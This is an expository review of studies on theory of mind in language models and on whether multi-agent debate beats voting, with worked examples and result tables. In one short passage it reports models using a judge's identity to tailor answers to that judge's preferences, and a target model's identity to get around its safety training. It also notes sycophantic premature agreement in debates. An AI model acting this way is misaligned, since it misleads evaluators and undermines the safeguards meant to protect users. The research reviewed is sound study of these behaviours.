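In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could solve theory-of-mind tasks, and suggested that the ability might have emerged spontaneously. The same year, Tomer Ullman showed that trivial changes to these tasks could make a model fail. For example, when a character looked at a transparent bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", the model still answered that the character expected chocolate.

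Those scores are now mostly of historical interest. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, give two reasons for distrusting such tests. First, the pre-training data probably included very similar stories, so models may answer from the story's familiar structure. Second, even a model that infers what Sally believes may be unable to use that inference when making a decision.

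Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, propose two requirements for a fair test. The subject and the other agent must differ in what they know, in a way that learned sequences of behaviour can't explain. The subject must also be unable to solve the task by noticing what stands out or which things usually go together. In their tests of open models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI, general reading comprehension improved over time, but accuracy fell as the questions about minds got harder.

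### Questions about a conversation

*ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) is a set of test questions built from conversations between two models. Two copies of Llama 3 70B played characters with different goals and personalities, and neither copy was given the other character's goal or personality. Before each line, a prompt made the model write a thought in brackets, which the script removed before passing the line to the other model. One speaker's thought might begin "I feel" and the other's "I think that she feels".

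The answers come from the characters' hidden thoughts. If Alice's thought is that she feels frustrated, but Bob's is that she feels relieved, then Bob has a false belief about her feelings. A question can then ask what Bob thinks Alice feels. This is a second-order question because it asks what one person thinks is in another's mind, whereas a first-order question would ask what Alice feels. The three wrong answers are thoughts the same character had at other points in the conversation, so they all sound like that character.

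The test has about 5,400 questions on 753 conversations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the nine models, for people, and for a simple rule that picks the answer sharing the most words with the question. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Questions | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o mini | People | Word-overlap rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.9 | 73.5 | 87.3 | 36.8 |
| What a speaker knows | 74.8 | 73.3 | 96.9 | 42.3 |
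| What the partner thinks the speaker knows | 73.6 | 69.6 | 87.5 | 40.2 |
| The same, where the partner is wrong | 63.6 | 58.6 | 93.8 | 46.3 |
| What the partner wrongly thinks the speaker feels | 69.1 | 72.0 | 71.9 | 29.1 |

The models fell furthest behind people when one speaker was wrong about what the other knew. Some smaller models did worse on these questions than the word-overlap rule. GPT-4o mini matched people on false beliefs about feelings, but people answered only 32 questions of each type, so their score of 71.9% (23 correct answers) could be off by 15 points.

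The answer key has problems too. In one check, the researchers let each model read the other's thoughts, goals and personality. Human judges still found a misunderstanding in 30.5% of a sample, compared with 51% when all of this was hidden. Either the models ignored what they could read, or the judges sometimes mistook two differently worded thoughts for a misunderstanding. We also don't know whether the thought in brackets shaped the line that followed. Shinoda and colleagues warn that comparing Llama models with others on this test is unfair because a Llama model wrote the conversations.

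A model taking this test reads a finished conversation as an outsider. Aoshima and Akiyama point out that a model that succeeds as an outsider may not succeed as a participant, since a speaker often lacks facts that a reader of the story would have. Psychologists also have tests for participants, such as the director task, in which a person follows instructions from a partner who can't see some of the objects the person sees. The person has to work out which object the partner means.

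### Predicting a partner and acting on the prediction

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, separate two abilities that people usually have together. *Literal theory of mind* is the ability to predict another agent's behaviour, which they take to include its beliefs and intentions. *Functional theory of mind* is the ability to adapt to that agent by responding rationally to what it does. They measure the first by the error in a model's predictions and the second by regret, the reward a model loses by not giving the best response:

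regret = Σ<sub>t=1…T</sub> (r*<sub>t</sub> − r<sub>t</sub>)

Here r<sub>t</sub> is the model's reward in round t, r*<sub>t</sub> is the reward for the best possible play against this partner, and T is the number of rounds.

In the simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, paper earns 1 point every round. Random play averages 0, so its regret is 1 point per round.

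| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple counting program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Llama 2 predicted nearly all of its partner's moves but played about as well as a random player. The newer Llama 3 70B did better, but its regret was 0.238 even when the prompt gave it the partner's next move. The counting program had lower regret, although it was not given the scoring rules or any initial information about its partner.

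DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, showed the opposite pattern, playing almost perfectly but predicting its partner poorly when asked. Its skill was also narrow, since its regret in the same game rose to 0.906 against a tit-for-tat partner, which reacts to the player's earlier moves.

These results are a good reason to measure prediction and action separately, but part of the gap depends on how the researchers asked for predictions. Mixtral's predictions fell from 96.7% to 59.6% correct when it had to answer a question instead of continuing a record of the game. Functional success here also doesn't require representing a mind, because the partner has no private knowledge and a program that counts moves adapts to it very well. Riemer and colleagues accept this, since they use "theory of mind" to describe behaviour, however a system produces it.

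*DialToM* (2026) applies the distinction to conversations. In one set of tasks, models look back at speakers' mental states, and in another they forecast how the dialogue will continue. By Riemer and colleagues' definitions, the second set seems closer to literal than to functional theory of mind, because a forecast is still a prediction about others.

### A control with a hidden key

A researcher can test whether a model adjusts its messages to what its partner knows by keeping the conversation the same and changing only what the partner has seen. Suppose one model plays the owner of a holiday cottage and the other plays a guest. The owner's prompt says that the cleaner moved the shed key from its hook to a blue tin this morning. The guest asks about bicycles, the owner replies that they are in the shed, and the guest says, "Great, I'll go down in a minute." The owner speaks next.

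The researcher runs this scenario twice with the same visible dialogue. In one run, the owner's prompt adds that the guest was out when the cleaner moved the key. In the other, it adds that the guest watched from the kitchen. Only the first guest needs to hear about the tin. A model that only imitates how considerate hosts talk may mention the tin to both guests.

If the researcher samples the owner's next message many times in each run, the measure is a simple difference:

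D = P(tells the guest about the tin, if the guest didn't see) − P(tells the guest about the tin, if the guest saw)

A model that tells 95% of the guests who were out and 90% of those who watched has a D of 0.05, while a model that tells 95% of the first group and 15% of the second has a D of 0.80. A reader who saw only conversations with guests who were out would find both models equally thoughtful, because both tell 95% of those guests.

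The guest's lines have to come from a fixed script, because a second model that had seen the key might hint at it. The two prompts should contain the same words, or the model might react to the word "out" without inferring what the guest missed. One prompt could say that the guest watched the cleaner move the key but was out when she moved the lamp, and the other could swap the key and the lamp. A cautious model might mention the tin even to a guest who knows about it, because repeating it does little harm, so the researcher could deduct a point each time the model tells the guest something the guest already knew.

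In a third run, only the guest's prompt would include the fact that the guest saw the key. The owner would have no way of knowing this, so its messages should be no different from those in a run where neither prompt mentions it. If they differ, the script is leaking private information. An owner that has lost its role and begun to talk like the guest could also fail the test, because it may mix up the two sets of facts.

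For a second-order version, the guest watches the cleaner in both runs. What changes is the guest's belief about the owner.

| What the owner's prompt adds | A message that fits |
|---|---|
| The guest was out when the cleaner moved the key | The key is in the blue tin |
| The guest watched the cleaner move the key | Have a good ride |
| The guest watched, and knows that the owner has heard about it | Have a good ride |
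| The guest watched, but thinks the owner believes the key is still on the hook | I know about the tin, so no need to explain. Have a good ride |

In the last two rows, the guest knows where the key is. A model that tracks only what the guest knows about the key's location will write the same message in both rows, so any reliable difference has to come from what the guest thinks the owner knows.

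### Choosing the same word without talking

Rocca and colleagues' experiment resembles this control, except that the players never exchange messages. It uses Schelling points, which are choices people converge on without communicating because each expects the others to make them. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words in random order, and they win if they pick the same word.

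In one game, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The prompts state who knows whose profession, and whether each player is aware of what the other knows. The researchers worked out in advance which word rational players should choose:

| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches | It suits both |
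| The tailor knows the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to pick "fabric", and the tailor can work this out |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle | It is linked to neither |

The experiment used ten such scenarios, 14 models and three kinds of prompt. One prompt asked only for a word, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third asked the model to consider what the other player knew. Each model played 90 games.

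Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly all games of the first two types. Most other models did so in only about 20–30% of games in which one player knew more. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word in one game out of 16, so the weaker models still did better than chance. When they failed, it was usually because the player who knew more didn't account for what the other didn't know. In the example, the tailor would pick "fabric" or "stitches".

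When neither player knew the other's profession, most models reached the expected word in 10–30% of games when prompted to consider the other player's knowledge, and almost never otherwise. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that prompt. In many failed games of various types, models described both players' knowledge correctly in their written reasoning but still chose badly. This game therefore also shows the gap between literal and functional theory of mind.

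The low scores when neither player knows who the other is are less convincing, because the word list reveals some of the hidden information. A tailor who sees "scalpel" and "stitches" can guess that the partner is a surgeon, and a surgeon who sees "fabric" and "stitches" can guess that the partner is a tailor. Both might then sensibly choose "stitches". They would win the game, but the researchers would count this as coordination on the wrong word.

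Gemini 3.1 Pro also labelled the reasoning and generated the scenarios, so the other models had to match its idea of which words go with which jobs. The experiment had no human players, so we don't know how often two people would succeed. The contrast between the first two types of game is still good evidence, because the professions and words stay the same and only the players' knowledge changes.

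### What to tell, and to whom

*SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in workplace conversations where saying too much is as bad as saying too little. In one scenario, a manager, a personnel officer and a finance officer plan layoffs, and the personnel officer has to help without revealing that a particular employee is on protected leave. Each of the 160 scenarios has three to five agents, all running on the same model, which can write to everyone or send private messages.

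A model judge scored agents from 0 to 1 on four things: whether they shared the facts they should, whether they asked the right colleague for facts they lacked, how quickly they learned what they needed, and how often they leaked secrets. The overall score is the geometric mean of the four, so failing completely on any one brings it to zero.

GPT-5 had the best result, 0.62. All the models were worst at asking, with scores from 0.13 to 0.32, although each agent had a list of which roles were likely to know what. In about 80% of the failures, the agent never asked. Agents shared most useful information in the first four rounds or not at all, though conversations averaged about 18 rounds.

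The researchers also had each agent keep notes on what every other agent knew, wanted and thought of it. This raised GPT-4o's overall score from 0.15 to 0.40. Because notes of any kind might help a model stay organised, they also ran a version in which GPT-4o kept notes only on its own plans, with the same length and frequency of updates.

| GPT-4o's notes | Sharing | Asking | Speed | Leaks (lower is better) | Overall |
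|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About its own plans | 0.472 | 0.332 | 0.315 | 0.071 | 0.329 |
| About the other agents | 0.542 | 0.274 | 0.447 | 0.027 | 0.402 |

Notes about the others worked better overall, especially for sharing information and avoiding leaks. This is some of the best evidence that modelling a partner's knowledge makes a practical difference. Notes about its own plans made GPT-4o better at asking questions, which makes sense because a speaker has to notice what it doesn't know before it can ask.

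The comparison used only one model, which is now old. Because the prompt made the model track its partners, the results aren't evidence that it would do so unprompted. The agents also had explicit lists of what they could and couldn't share, so a model could do fairly well at sharing by going through its list.

### Changing beliefs without speaking

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, used a task without conversation. A model had to make characters believe certain things by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. For example, to make Olivia falsely believe that a clock is in the cupboard, the model can bring her into the room, put the clock in the cupboard, send her out and then remove the clock. Harder tasks involved one character's belief about another's belief, or combined up to three goals.

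Six models each attempted 600 tasks, covering 120 goals in each of five settings, such as a hotel and a wedding. Each task also had a question version, in which the model read a story that achieved the goal and had to answer every question about it correctly to pass. The table gives pass rates, calculated from the published counts, for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| Model | Question version | Action version |
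|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | Under 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

On the questions alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have ranked first and GPT-5 would have ranked behind both of the stronger Claude models. But when GPT-5 couldn't say what the characters believed, it could usually still bring the belief about. Of the tasks whose questions it failed, it passed the action version of 74, or 73%.

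Forty people completed the same tasks between them with a click-and-drag interface, after passing two easy ones. Their performance fell between that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Both people and models did better when the belief they had to plant was true. Slater and colleagues find this mildly reassuring, because planting a false belief is more likely to be harmful.

The characters in these tasks are much simpler than a conversation partner. They go where the model sends them and never suspect anything or draw their own conclusions, so tracking who was in the room is enough to know what everyone believes. The hidden key task tests this part of theory of mind, but a conversation partner can also doubt what it hears.

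### Better scores and real users

If tests of theory of mind measure something useful, models that score higher on them should be better partners. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, took four methods that raise such scores and applied them to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Two were prompts that made the model reflect or take the other person's perspective, and two were further training. (They couldn't apply one of the training methods to GPT-4o.)

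None of the methods produced a statistically significant improvement when the models helped simulated users with coding, editing, or questions in maths, physics and ethics. GPT-4o's overall score on the questions was 83.2 without any method and 83.4 with the best one. One training method lowered Llama's physics score by 6.6 points.

In counselling conversations, the methods generally helped a little. The largest overall gain was 0.21 points, on scores of about 7.5, but both training methods significantly lowered Llama's ethics scores. A hundred people then chatted with several versions of a model and ranked the replies without knowing which version produced each one. The researchers concluded that the gains were mostly too small for users to notice.

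This is good evidence that higher test scores don't automatically carry over to conversation. It is weaker evidence about whether theory of mind is useful, because someone who asks a physics question may have no private knowledge that affects the answer. In the workplace scenarios, each agent held facts that others needed, and there, keeping notes about the others did help. (Whether conversation between models makes their answers more accurate is a separate matter.)

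### Recognising the partner

A speaker can also adapt to who its partner is. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025) define *interlocutor awareness* as the ability to identify a conversation partner and its characteristics. They gave models a text, such as a maths solution or an article summary, and asked which model family had written it. The texts came from five families, including GPT, Claude and Llama.

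Models were best at recognising their own family, often with over 90% accuracy, though this may partly reflect a habit of naming their own family. On maths solutions, GPT models had an F1 score of 0.37 for recognising GPT. This score combines the share of GPT texts that a model identified with the share of its "GPT" answers that were right. A model that always answered "GPT" would score 0.33 if each family had written a fifth of the texts.

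Models were better at recognizing other families that were familiar to them. They correctly identified the family behind 33.8% of texts when the model that wrote them was released before their training data ended, and 14.9% when it was released later. Random guessing among five families would give 20%.

Choi and colleagues then tested whether knowing the partner's identity changes what a model writes. One model, the sender, explained how to approach a maths problem, and another, the solver, tried to solve it. The sender received either the solver's name or only the words "another agent". Naming a weaker solver, such as Mistral 7B, raised its accuracy by up to 10%, apparently because the senders gave more structured explanations. Strong solvers hardly benefited. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations worked about equally well whether or not it knew the solver's name.

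This reaches the third level of evidence, since the message changes to suit the partner. But the sender learns only the solver's reputation from a name, not what the solver knows about this problem. A better test would sometimes give a false name. If explanations written "for Mistral 7B" help every solver equally, the name has only prompted a clearer explanation. Knowing the partner's identity can also cause harm. Choi and colleagues found that models could use a judge's identity to tailor answers to its preferences, and a target's identity to get around its safety training.

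Recognising a partner can also mean telling a person from a model that imitates one. In the coding-session test from Anthropic's April 2026 card, the imitating model received the assistant's replies and a summary of the user and of each message, then wrote the messages out in full. When Claude Mythos Preview imitated users, it included real signs of human authorship, such as typos, long file paths, short messages and unexplained commands. Claude Haiku 4.5 mistook many of these for signs of AI writing.

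Anthropic reports that detection is improving faster than imitation. However, every model judged only its own imitations, so a high score can mean either that the model detects imitations well or that it imitates poorly. Having each model judge all the others' imitations would distinguish between these explanations.

Much of the difference between people and models is style, which training can change. Naous and colleagues measured variety of wording in opening messages and got 94% for real users, 74% for GPT-4o playing a user, and 95% for a model they had trained on the user's side of conversations. In *TRACER* (2026), human judges picked out general-purpose models imitating users over 98% of the time, but with a small model trained for the purpose they were right 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. A model could also recognise a partner perfectly by its typos without tracking what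 the partner knows, and so still tell the guest about a key the guest has already seen.

### What success would mean

A model that passes such tests may be tracking its partner's knowledge, or it may have learned what people usually say or do in similar situations. It may also predict its partner's behavior from what it would do in the partner's place, which works especially well when the partner is a copy of itself.

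Several results are consistent with models relying on learned regularities. In Slater and colleagues' tasks, the setting affected models' success more than people's. The models did somewhat better in the hotel and worse at the wedding, although in both settings the same kinds of people and objects moved between the same kinds of rooms. In the word game, weaker models sometimes succeeded through word association when both players knew everything, but then failed when the players knew different things.

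Regularities of conversation can't explain GPT-5's success at planting beliefs, because nobody talks in those tasks. It could still have learned from the many published versions of the Sally story to show the person the object, send them out, and then move it. Slater and colleagues don't rule out such shortcuts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results in the word game are harder to explain this way, since it had to change its answer when only the players' knowledge changed. A learned rule that handles all such changes correctly would be hard to distinguish from tracking what the other player knows.

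Behaviour alone may not show whether a model tracks what its partner knows. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), also discusses beliefs at the level of a model's internal representations and mechanisms. In the cottage example, researchers could look for activations that differ according to whether the guest has seen the key. If changing those activations while keeping the prompt the same made the owner mention the tin or leave it out, the model would be using a representation of what the guest has seen.

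Similarity between partners is the least tested of the three explanations. Rocca and colleagues paired every model with itself, and all the agents in each workplace scenario ran on the same model. Choi and colleagues found larger gains when senders wrote for themselves or for a model from the same developer. Aoshima and Akiyama note that theory of mind presupposes a self and others who are separate but built alike. They add that people and language models can't be assumed to be alike in this way.

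A model can legitimately predict its partner's choice by working out what it would choose in the partner's place. People do this too, and it still takes some skill when the partner knows less. Gemini 3.1 Pro, playing the tailor, had to work out what it would choose as a surgeon who knew nothing about the tailor. But the method fails when the partner makes decisions differently, which is one reason to test models with unfamiliar partners, as Riemer and colleagues did with players that always made the same move.

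The word game could test this with one more sentence in the tailor's prompt, saying that the surgeon always picks whichever word comes first in the alphabet. The tailor will then choose "bicycle" if it uses this information, and "scalpel" if it instead picks the word it would choose as a surgeon.

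## Whether conversation improves reasoning

When two models discuss a maths problem, researchers can test whether the conversation helped without interpreting it, because the final answer is either right or wrong. They usually do this with *multi-agent debate*, in which several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and then answer again. (Despite the name, many versions don't assign sides.) A debate often ends with a better answer than a model's first attempt, but it uses several times as much computation. A single model can also use extra computation, for example by answering five times and keeping the most common answer. The conversation itself has helped only if the debate beats methods like this.

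### Debates in 2023

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) used a procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* that later studies still test. Several copies of ChatGPT, usually three, each answer a question alone. A script then sends each copy the others' answers and working, and prompts it to update its own answer. This repeats for a set number of rounds.

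One published debate has only two copies of a model. The problem is to find the total number of gems in a chest that contains 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The second copy correctly finds 140 rubies, 280 emeralds and a total of 595. The first copy sets up a faulty equation, tries some numbers and settles on 225. After reading the other answer, it accepts the 140 rubies but wrongly subtracts 35 from the emeralds, which gives a total of 560. It switches to 595 in the next round.

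| Method | Arithmetic | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One model revising its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Majority vote of three copies | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Debate among three copies | 81.8% | 85.0% |

Debate produced at least six answers per question and the vote only three, so the comparison favours debate. The margins of error for school maths are consistent with a test of about 100 questions, which would make debate's lead over the vote about four questions. Its lead of nearly 13 points in arithmetic is harder to dismiss. On multiple-choice exam questions, debate scored 71.1% and a single answer 63.9%, but the published comparison does not include a vote.

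In many cases, all the copies started with wrong answers but ended with the right one, which a vote over their first answers could not have produced. Du and colleagues also found that the models agreed with each other rather easily, perhaps because of their post-training. Prompts that made the models slower to give up their own solutions led to longer debates and better answers.

### A model locked into its first answer

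A model can also check its own work without a partner. Liang, He and colleagues (2023) argue in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* that this often fails because of what they call *degeneration of thought*. Once a model is confident in an answer, it produces no new ideas when it reflects on it, even if the answer is wrong.

A puzzle illustrates this. It asks how many times a small circle turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle with three times its radius. Dividing one circumference by the other gives three, but the correct answer is four, because the small circle's centre travels around a path with four times the small circle's radius. The model answered three, reviewed its work, and wrote that it was confident in its formula.

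In this version of debate, one model defends an answer, a second is told to disagree, and a third judges and can end the debate after any round. In the circle puzzle, the second model pointed out that the small circle makes an extra turn by going around the large one, and the judge accepted four turns as the answer.

One test used 200 questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. GPT-3.5 got 26% right with a single answer, 27.5% after reflecting on its work, 29.5% with a vote over several answers, and 37% with debate. GPT-4 got 51% right with a single answer.

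This test suits a debater that always disagrees, because about three-quarters of the model's first answers were wrong. On an easier test, the same instruction would mostly produce objections to correct answers. Liang and colleagues also ran their experiments at temperature 0, where repeated answers are nearly identical. If they used this setting for the vote as well, there were few different answers to vote on, which may have weakened its results.

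Getting a model to change its answer is apparently easier than getting it to correct a wrong one. On a translation test, debate produced much more varied wording than self-reflection, with the difference between the first and later translations scoring 49.7 out of 100 compared with 19.3. But the error rate on ambiguous phrases was only slightly lower with debate, at 24.8% compared with 29.0%.

### Debate against a vote

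Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate with voting on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, school maths, medical exam questions and formal logic. Five copies of a model first answered alone. The vote used only these answers, while in the debates the copies went on to debate for two, three or five rounds before voting. The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks for two small models, and one model's arithmetic score.

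| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Qwen, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.0% | 62.0% | 81.4% |
| Vote over five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% | 99.0% |
| Two rounds, each copy reads all the others | 73.8% | 69.3% | 76.0% |
| Five rounds, each copy reads all the others | 70.5% | 67.6% | 67.0% |
| Two rounds, each copy reads only some others | 73.3% | 69.9% | 84.0% |
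| Two rounds, one copy combines the answers | 65.5% | 60.9% | 43.0% |

The vote had the best average for both models, using five answers per question compared with 15 for a two-round debate. Half of the 18 debate settings in this comparison averaged below a single answer, although Choi, Zhu and Li write that debate consistently beat it. Longer debates were usually worse than shorter ones.

Qwen's entire gap between the vote and the best debate comes from arithmetic. On the other six benchmarks, Qwen averages 73.2% with the vote and 73.4% with the two-round debate in which every model reads all the others. For Llama, the vote still leads by about 2.5 points without arithmetic. So debate was clearly harmful in one case, slightly worse than voting in another, and otherwise made little difference.

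A larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, gave a similar result, scoring 75.7% on school maths with one answer, 94.3% with a vote and 94.0% after two rounds of debate. Giving copies of the smaller Qwen model different personas, such as a doctor and a psychologist, helped on the medical questions, where debate scored 84.2% and voting scored 82.4%. With a different set of personas on school maths, voting scored 93.7% and debate scored 80.3%.

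The single-model baseline here is one ordinary answer, so it doesn't show what one model could achieve with as much computation as a debate uses. Choi, Zhu and Li cite earlier work in which debate did no better than advanced single-model methods, and in which well-prompted single models sometimes beat it. A fair test would let one model use as many tokens as the debaters read and write in total, whether for longer reasoning, revisions or repeated attempts. This comparison matters even more for a pair than for a group, because a vote between two models that disagree is a tie.

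The 7B and 8B models are also small and now old. Newer models that reason at length before replying may make fewer mistakes for a partner to correct, but they may also be better at finding the ones that remain.

### Why exchange alone may not help

Ko and Geiping cite a 2024 proof by Andrew Estornell and Yang Liu that models with similar capabilities converge on the majority opinion. If a debate does this, it ends with the answer that an initial vote would have given. This corrects a copy whose first answer was an unusual mistake, but if most copies share a misconception, the few that had the right answer will abandon it. Two speakers who disagree have no majority between them, so the result is mainly relevant to larger groups.

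Choi, Zhu and Li base their explanation on a model of how each speaker updates its beliefs. In the model, each speaker has an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. It answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. Whenever it hears a partner's answer, it adds a ball of that colour.

Suppose both speakers start with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. If a speaker hears the right answer, its chance rises to 4/6. If it hears the wrong one, its chance falls to 3/6. Its expected chance after one exchange is

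0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

The expected chance has not changed, and it won't change in later rounds, because gains and losses cancel out on average. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. In an individual debate, a speaker may still become nearly certain of a right or a wrong answer after many rounds.

Unlike conversation, voting combines answers before they influence each other. If five independent copies each have an 81.4% chance of being right, at least three of them will be right about 95% of the time. The vote can do better if the wrong answers are scattered, since two matching right answers may then be enough to win. Once the copies have read each other's answers, they tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote among them corrects less. Voting also depends on the right answer being the most likely one. If a particular wrong answer is more likely, adding voters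 makes the result worse.

As evidence for the martingale, Choi, Zhu and Li report that the average accuracy of individual copies stayed essentially flat over the rounds. Qwen's arithmetic scores seem to be an exception. Its single-answer accuracy was 81.4%. After three rounds in which all five copies read one another's answers, their vote was right on 67% of questions. When the vote is wrong, at most two of the five copies can be right, so their average accuracy was at most 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.4, or about 80%. It was probably well below that, because debating copies tend to agree. The exchange therefore probably made the individual copies less accurate as well as more alike.

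These scores don't fit convergence on the initial majority either, since that would have preserved the first vote's score of 99%. The two theories explain why debate may fail to beat a vote, but not why it lowered scores so much here.

### When the assumptions fail

The martingale result for a single speaker assumes that its partners are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. Suppose the speaker with a 60% chance of being right talks to one with a 90% chance, and each urn holds the equivalent of five balls. In this model, after one exchange, the weaker speaker's expected chance rises to 65% and the stronger one's falls to 85%, so their average stays at 75%. Choi, Zhu and Li prove a similar result for groups of unequal speakers.

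The more questionable assumption is that every answer counts equally, whatever reasons come with it. If a speaker can check an argument, right answers should influence it more than wrong ones. Suppose a right answer adds two balls because its working survives a check, while a wrong one still adds one. For two speakers who start at 60%, the expected chance becomes

0.6 × 5/7 + 0.4 × 3/6 ≈ 0.63

One of Du and colleagues' examples has a solution that a partner could check. Someone writes positive integers on the six faces of a cube and labels each corner with the product of the three faces that meet there. The corner labels add up to 1,001, and the question asks for the sum of the faces. The corner total equals the product of the three sums of opposite faces, which is hard to notice but easy for a partner to confirm by multiplying out the sums. Since 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13, the faces add up to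 31. In the published debate, only one of three copies of the model answered 31 at first, and all three did a round later. The excerpt leaves out their reasoning, so we can't tell whether the other two checked the solution.

Choi, Zhu and Li also tested how much debate could gain from protecting right answers. In their "oracle" version, a copy that gives the right answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. Qwen's average rose to between 82% and 84%, well above the vote. This overstates what discussion could achieve, because a copy that changes its answer at random will eventually hit the right one and then keep it.

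The researchers also tried the majority's answer as a substitute for the answer key, which nobody has in practice. In one version, a copy keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. In another, each copy adopts the majority's answer with 30% probability. These versions averaged about 76% after two rounds, better than ordinary debate but slightly below the plain vote.

A calculator or a program that tests code could replace the oracle on some tasks. But a single model could use the same tool and try several times, so a pair with a tool has to outperform that baseline.

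The advantage of conversation is clearest when the speakers know different things. In Davidson and colleagues' maze task, a hundred copies of a model with the same half of the map could vote on a route and still not know what the other half contained. The workplace tests of information-sharing also give the speakers different information. In both cases, the right answer may not be among the first answers, in which case voting can't produce it.

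### Corrected and spoiled answers

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many answers a discussion corrected and how many it made wrong. Suppose a pair of models answers 60 of 100 questions correctly before discussion. If the discussion corrects 12 of the 40 wrong answers and makes 9 of the 60 right ones wrong, accuracy rises from 60% to 63%.

| Before discussion | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Total |
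|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Wrong | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 63 | 37 | 100 |

Accuracy rises by 3 points, from 60% to 63%, because the pair corrects 12 of its 100 answers and spoils 9. Some of the 28 answers that were wrong both before and after the conversation may also have changed. A different pair could gain the same 3 points by correcting 3 answers and spoiling none. The first pair finds many errors but can't reliably tell them from correct work. It would reach 72% if it kept all its right answers. The second pair already keeps its right answers, so it needs to find more errors.

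The two flows also help to predict what happens on easier or harder questions. This pair corrects 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 15% of its right ones. If a is the starting accuracy, c the correction rate and s the spoiling rate, then

change in accuracy = c(1 − a) − s × a

The change is zero when a = c / (c + s), which is two-thirds for this pair. If the pair started at 80% with the same rates, it would correct 6 answers in every 100 questions and spoil 12, so its accuracy would fall to 74%. This is only a rough guide, because the rates probably vary with the difficulty of the questions. Starting accuracy may help explain why debate improved GPT-3.5's results on Liang and colleagues' puzzles, where it started at 26%, and hurt Qwen's in arithmetic, where it started at 81%. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Llama started at 73% in arithmetic and still improved to 82% after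 two rounds.

A gain of 3 points on 100 questions, from 12 corrected answers and 9 spoiled ones, is weak evidence that discussion helps. If each change were equally likely to correct or spoil an answer, at least 12 of the 21 changes would be corrections about a third of the time.

Some answers would change without any discussion, because a model that answers twice doesn't always give the same answer. Researchers can measure this by asking each model to reconsider its answer without showing it the partner's answer. Corrections are evidence that the partner helped only if they are more common after discussion than after reconsidering alone. Likewise, right answers that become wrong are evidence of harm only if they are more common after discussion.

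### How an answer changes hands

The gem debate contains most of the moves that recur in these conversations. It begins with two *proposals*, 225 and 595. In the next round the first copy makes a *repair*, replacing its 40 rubies with 140 and showing the subtraction. The repair is incomplete because the copy then makes the new mistake with the emeralds. In a *challenge*, one model points out a specific problem in a proposal for its partner to check, as the opponent did with the extra turn in the circle puzzle.

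Nobody challenges the 560, but the first copy switches to 595 without mentioning the emeralds. This is *premature agreement*, which means accepting an answer before anyone has resolved the disagreement. The first copy's last message repeats word for word what the second copy wrote one round earlier, including its statement of agreement with "the second agent". The second copy then gives the same result again. This *repeated restatement* makes the agreement look firmer but adds no reason to believe the result.

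The final answer is correct, so this exchange scores as a successful correction. But if the second copy had been wrong, the same message would have spread its error. It helps to look for the point in such a transcript where someone identifies the mistake, because agreement alone can have several causes, including the kinds of apparent sycophancy described earlier.

Whenever a model changes its answer, a researcher could record the move that came just before. If most corrections follow a specific challenge and most changes from right to wrong follow the partner stating its answer without reasons, the script could require a speaker to identify an error before changing its answer. That rule should prevent some premature agreement, though a model might satisfy it by inventing an error.

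### Public messages and private reasoning

In the 2023 debates, the copies exchanged their full working. If a script withholds the private reasoning and the reply contains little more than an answer, the partner can't check the steps, and the urn model describes the exchange more realistically. Forwarding the working gives the partner more to check, but also more text to copy.

Two models can also agree in their messages even when their private reasoning differs. One may have found its mistake, and the other may have just stopped objecting. In the hotel negotiations, too, some customers' private reasoning showed confusion that didn't appear in their polite messages.

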